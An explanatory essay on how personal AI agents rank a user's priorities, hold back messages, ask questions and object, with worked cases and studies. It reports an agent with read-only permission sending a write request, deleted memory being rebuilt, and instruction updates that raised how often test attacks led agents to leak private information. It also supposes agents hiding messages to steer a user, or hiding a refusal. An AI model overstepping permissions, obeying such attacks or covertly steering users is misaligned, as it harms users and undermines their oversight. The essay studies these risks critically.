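A priority-setting agent could put these ideas into practice in several ways, all of which take up some of the user's time or patience.

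| Mechanism | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A priority list that the user writes and can edit | The agent guessing what matters | Time to write it and keep it current |
| A label showing whether each ranking rests on an instruction or an inference | Guesses that look like the user's own rules | Clutter, and false confidence if a label is wrong |
| A visible record of what the agent held back | Omissions that the user can't see | Reading all of it would recreate the inbox |
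| Expiry dates on inferred goals | Guesses that outlast their reasons | Some correct guesses lapse too |
| Intervention depth set for each task | Unwanted actions and needless requests for approval | Set-up time, and tasks that fit no category |
| Scheduled reviews of priorities | Slow drift | Regular time, and a risk of approving by reflex |
| Easy refusal without repeated prompting | Nagging until the user gives in | No second reminder when the agent was right |

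The language model shouldn't write the labels on its own, because it can produce a plausible reason for any ranking. The software could instead attach the dated sentence that supports a ranking, such as "Please sign by noon on Tuesday" from the client's email. If nothing the translator has said supports a ranking, the software should label it as an inference. Her agent ranked work above family because she accepted more suggestions about work. If that ranking had been labeled "inferred from suggestions you accepted", she could have corrected it in the first week.

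The record of held-back items needs careful design, because a user who checks a few items at random will miss most mistakes. Suppose the agent leaves out 60 messages a day and is wrong about 1% of them, which comes to 12 mistakes in 20 days. If the translator checks five of the 60 at random each day, she will find only one of those 12 on average. The agent could do better by showing her the five it was least sure about, or the ones from people she knows. It should still include a random message now and then, because it can also be wrong about messages it was confident about leaving out.

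Expiry dates work best when they follow the reason for a goal, such as the festival's grant application. But the translator's agent should ask before deleting rules she wrote herself. It can bring up the older ones at a scheduled review.

A refusal should apply only to the item the user refused. If the translator dismisses a reminder to call the dentist, the agent shouldn't repeat it an hour later in different words. It can mention the call again if something changes, such as the dentist having only one appointment left this month. If she dismisses several reminders of the same kind, the agent can ask at the next review whether to stop sending them.

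### Testing policies that users can edit

*DoubleAgents*, a system for organising university talks, combines several of these mechanisms. It follows written policies that the user can edit, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails. Before acting, it proposes a plan and highlights the policy behind it. A dashboard shows who has replied and which dates are free. If no policy fits, the agent stops and asks the user.

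Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, give the example of a speaker who asks to present by Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed." The system saves this as a general policy, so it won't ask the next time a speaker wants to use Zoom.

Ten people used the system for two days with simulated speakers, and it was also tried in three real deployments. People became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the agent more. They still wanted control when something unexpected happened or the right action depended on the context.

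Relying more on an agent is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton likewise warn against assuming that more trust or less checking is better. Tests with simulated speakers can't show whether a clumsy email would cause lasting offence.

The Zoom example shows how hard it is for an agent to ask its user fewer questions without overgeneralising from the answers. If the agent saves no policy, it will have to ask again for every speaker, but if it saves the answer as a general policy, it may turn a favour for one professor into a rule for everyone. The agent could avoid both problems by asking, when the organiser approves the request, whether the approval is for this speaker or for all of them.

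### Testing updates to the agent's instructions

A user's settings offer little protection if the agent's maker can undo them with an update. An agent has standing instructions from its maker, and a new version might tell it to show more initiative or ask for fewer confirmations. The Kicker Research Team's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a way to check such updates for Kicker, the team's own health assistant. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, but here only the written instructions change.)

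The procedure runs the old and new instructions on the same test cases, tries to repair any failures, and keeps the old instructions if no new version passes. The team tested it with two deliberately risky updates. One encouraged the agent to accept reasonable offers and keep reports short. The other pushed it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and avoid asking further questions.

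Across three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt these updates. The procedure mattered most for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Under its original instructions, 15% of test attacks led to a violation, such as disclosing private information. This rose to 28% with the milder update and 39% with the harsher one.

In another test, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a repaired update reduced violations from 10.7% to zero, but a broad handwritten rule about whose authority counts did equally well. Developers should probably write clear rules first and use the more elaborate repair procedure to check them. The final tests of these repairs included only one case where the owner had authorised the agent to share something, so they give only weak evidence of whether a repaired agent refuses too often.

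The team also found that an itinerary they deleted from the agent's memory reappeared after 11 idle minutes, because the agent still had the conversation it came from. An "edit" button for the user model is of little use if the agent can rebuild what the user removed. The software has a more thorough way to forget a subject, but the team didn't test it here.

The other fault was that the agent, with permission only to read, could still send a request to write a draft. Kicker's own software didn't block the request. Only the simulated outside service rejected it. Ordinary software needs to enforce limits on intervention depth, because a language model may choose the wrong depth even when it has been given the user's wishes.

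Broader tests of deference mostly cover chatbots. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Models supported users' agency only to a low or moderate degree. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Newer models may differ, but the result suggests that deference should not be treated as a single trait, because an agent could be very good at asking questions and still push its user towards particular values.

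### A book, a manager and a hard chapter

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The following invented case is harder because the agent has to weigh the user's rule, another person's request and its own suspicion.

A museum curator who is writing a book tells his agent on Monday, "The book comes first until noon on weekdays. Only interrupt me for something that can't wait." At 9:20 on Wednesday, his manager emails, "Urgent, please send the loan figures for the board." The board meets at three, and the figures took him an hour last time. The agent can also see that chapter 7, which he has called the hardest in the book, hasn't changed in eight working mornings, although he has reorganised his bibliography twice. It infers that he is avoiding the chapter.

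The agent should first check whether the request falls under the curator's exception. The word "urgent" shows how the manager feels, but the time of the meeting matters more. If the curator sees the email at noon, he will have three hours for an hour's work, so the agent should hold it until then. If the board met at 12:30 instead, the agent should interrupt him immediately. It should also interrupt him if it can't find out when the meeting is, because missing the deadline would hurt him much more than reading one line.

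The agent's suspicion about chapter 7 shouldn't affect this decision. If the agent held the email past noon or understated its importance in order to keep him at his desk, it would be using a guess about his character to overrule a rule he had stated clearly.

| Time | What the agent shows or says | What it holds back | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 9:20 | A silent count of held messages, which he can open | The email, until noon | "Held until noon under your rule from Monday. Board meets at 3." |
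| Wednesday, noon | The email at the top of his list, with last quarter's figures attached | Any comment on the chapter | When it showed him the email |
| Friday's review | "Chapter 7 hasn't changed since 19 November. Would you like to change anything about your mornings?" | Its theory that he is avoiding the chapter | His answer, in his own words, with the date |

On Friday, the agent should report what it observed without offering a theory about the curator's motives, which he would find harder to check than whether the chapter has changed. He may be reading, or waiting for an archive to reply. The agent also shouldn't add "avoids difficult work" to its user model, because it could then apply that note to his museum work. If he asks whether it thinks he's avoiding the chapter, it should tell him, and give the evidence and the other possible explanations.

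Suppose instead that he opens his inbox at 9:40, sees the request and starts on the figures. The agent can now point out, once, that the board doesn't meet until three and that his rule puts the book first until noon. If he carries on, it should help him with the figures and not mention the book again that morning. It should record this as an exception and leave the rule as it is. If he does the same on most mornings for two weeks, the agent can ask at a review whether the rule still suits him.

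The answer changes if the museum provides the agent. The museum may have instructed it to let managers' messages through at any time, and under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, that instruction would generally take precedence over the curator's. The agent should then show him the email at 9:20 and tell him that it is following the museum's rule. Otherwise he'll think the agent misjudged the email and waste time correcting the agent when he should be talking to his manager.

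### The cost of asking

An agent that asked its user about every choice it was unsure of would take up the attention it was supposed to save. Suppose the translator's agent is unsure about six items a day, and each question takes her 30 seconds to answer. If it asks all six questions in the morning briefing, she spends three minutes. If it asks them one at a time while she's translating, and she needs ten minutes to find her place after each, she loses more than an hour.

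Most of these questions can wait for the briefing, and the agent needn't ask some of them at all. If a wrong guess would do little harm and the translator could easily reverse it, the agent should make the guess and label it as an inference. It should ask when a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to notice, such as before it starts hiding a whole category of mail. It should also accept "you decide" as an answer, since Oh and colleagues found that too much checking can damage trust.

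The opposite problem is a user who hands over everything. Anthropic distinguishes asking Claude for direction on a small matter, such as whether to send a message now, from delegating all of one's decisions. An agent can't defer to a judgment its user no longer forms. A weekly review could help if the translator ranked five real items herself before seeing the agent's order. The agent could use any differences to learn what it had got wrong, and she would stay in practice at deciding what comes first.

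### When an agent may disagree

An agent that simply obeyed the latest instruction would often serve its user's impulses. The translator might agree at nine in the evening to a job that she'll regret the next morning. Her agent knows about her January rule and can see that her week is full, so it would serve her poorly by just accepting the job.

An agent has good grounds to object when its user is about to break a rule she set, seems to have missed a fact, or is about to do something she couldn't easily undo. It should give a reason she can check, such as "You asked for free evenings until summer, and this runs until ten." A claim that she always regrets evening work would be harder for her to assess. If the agent would merely have ranked her tasks differently, it should wait to raise that until they next review her priorities.

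One objection per decision is usually enough. The agent can object again if it learns something new, but not because the user ignored it the first time. Even mild resistance can have a large effect. In Yang's experiment, many people sent no letter once the assistant had questioned their decision. An agent that objected several times a day would have a lot of influence over its user's life, even if it always deferred in the end.

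Sometimes an agent should refuse outright. Askell and colleagues put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness, so Claude isn't supposed to help a user seriously harm someone else. But an agent should refuse openly. If a translator asks her agent to send a client a threatening message and it won't, it should tell her so rather than leave the message in her drafts and let her believe it was sent.

### Letting users bind their future selves

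Some users may want an agent that refuses certain requests they make later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The translator might likewise tell her agent in January, "If I try to take evening work before summer, don't help me."

The best argument for letting an agent keep a limit that its user asks it to drop is that people sometimes know in advance when their judgment will be poor. The smartphone users who set their own limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study seem to have had this foresight. An agent that dropped a limit whenever its user asked would be no help at the times the limit was meant for.

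The argument against it is that the translator may know more in March than she did in January. The evening course might lead to a permanent teaching post, or she might need the money because a large client has left. She couldn't have weighed these facts in January. An agent that keeps serving an old wish can also trap its user in it, as happens to the would-be poet in Carroll and colleagues' example.

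A delay is a good compromise. In the smartphone study, new limits took effect a day later. The translator's agent could similarly refuse to help her accept evening work until the next morning. If she still wants the job then, she probably isn't acting on impulse, and most clients can wait that long for an answer.

She should write the binding rule herself or approve its exact wording, and the rule should have an end date. The agent should withhold only its own help. It should still show her the evening offers and let her answer a client herself if the matter can't wait. Otherwise, the agent would be controlling her options, and she could lose a job if it misapplied the rule.

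The agent also shouldn't tighten or extend a binding rule on its own, even if the user keeps trying to break it. Her attempts may mean that she needs the rule or that it no longer suits her, and she has to decide which. The agent's maker should have no say either, because some binding rules would be very profitable for it. For example, a company would gain from an agent that persuaded her in January to make her subscription harder to cancel in June.
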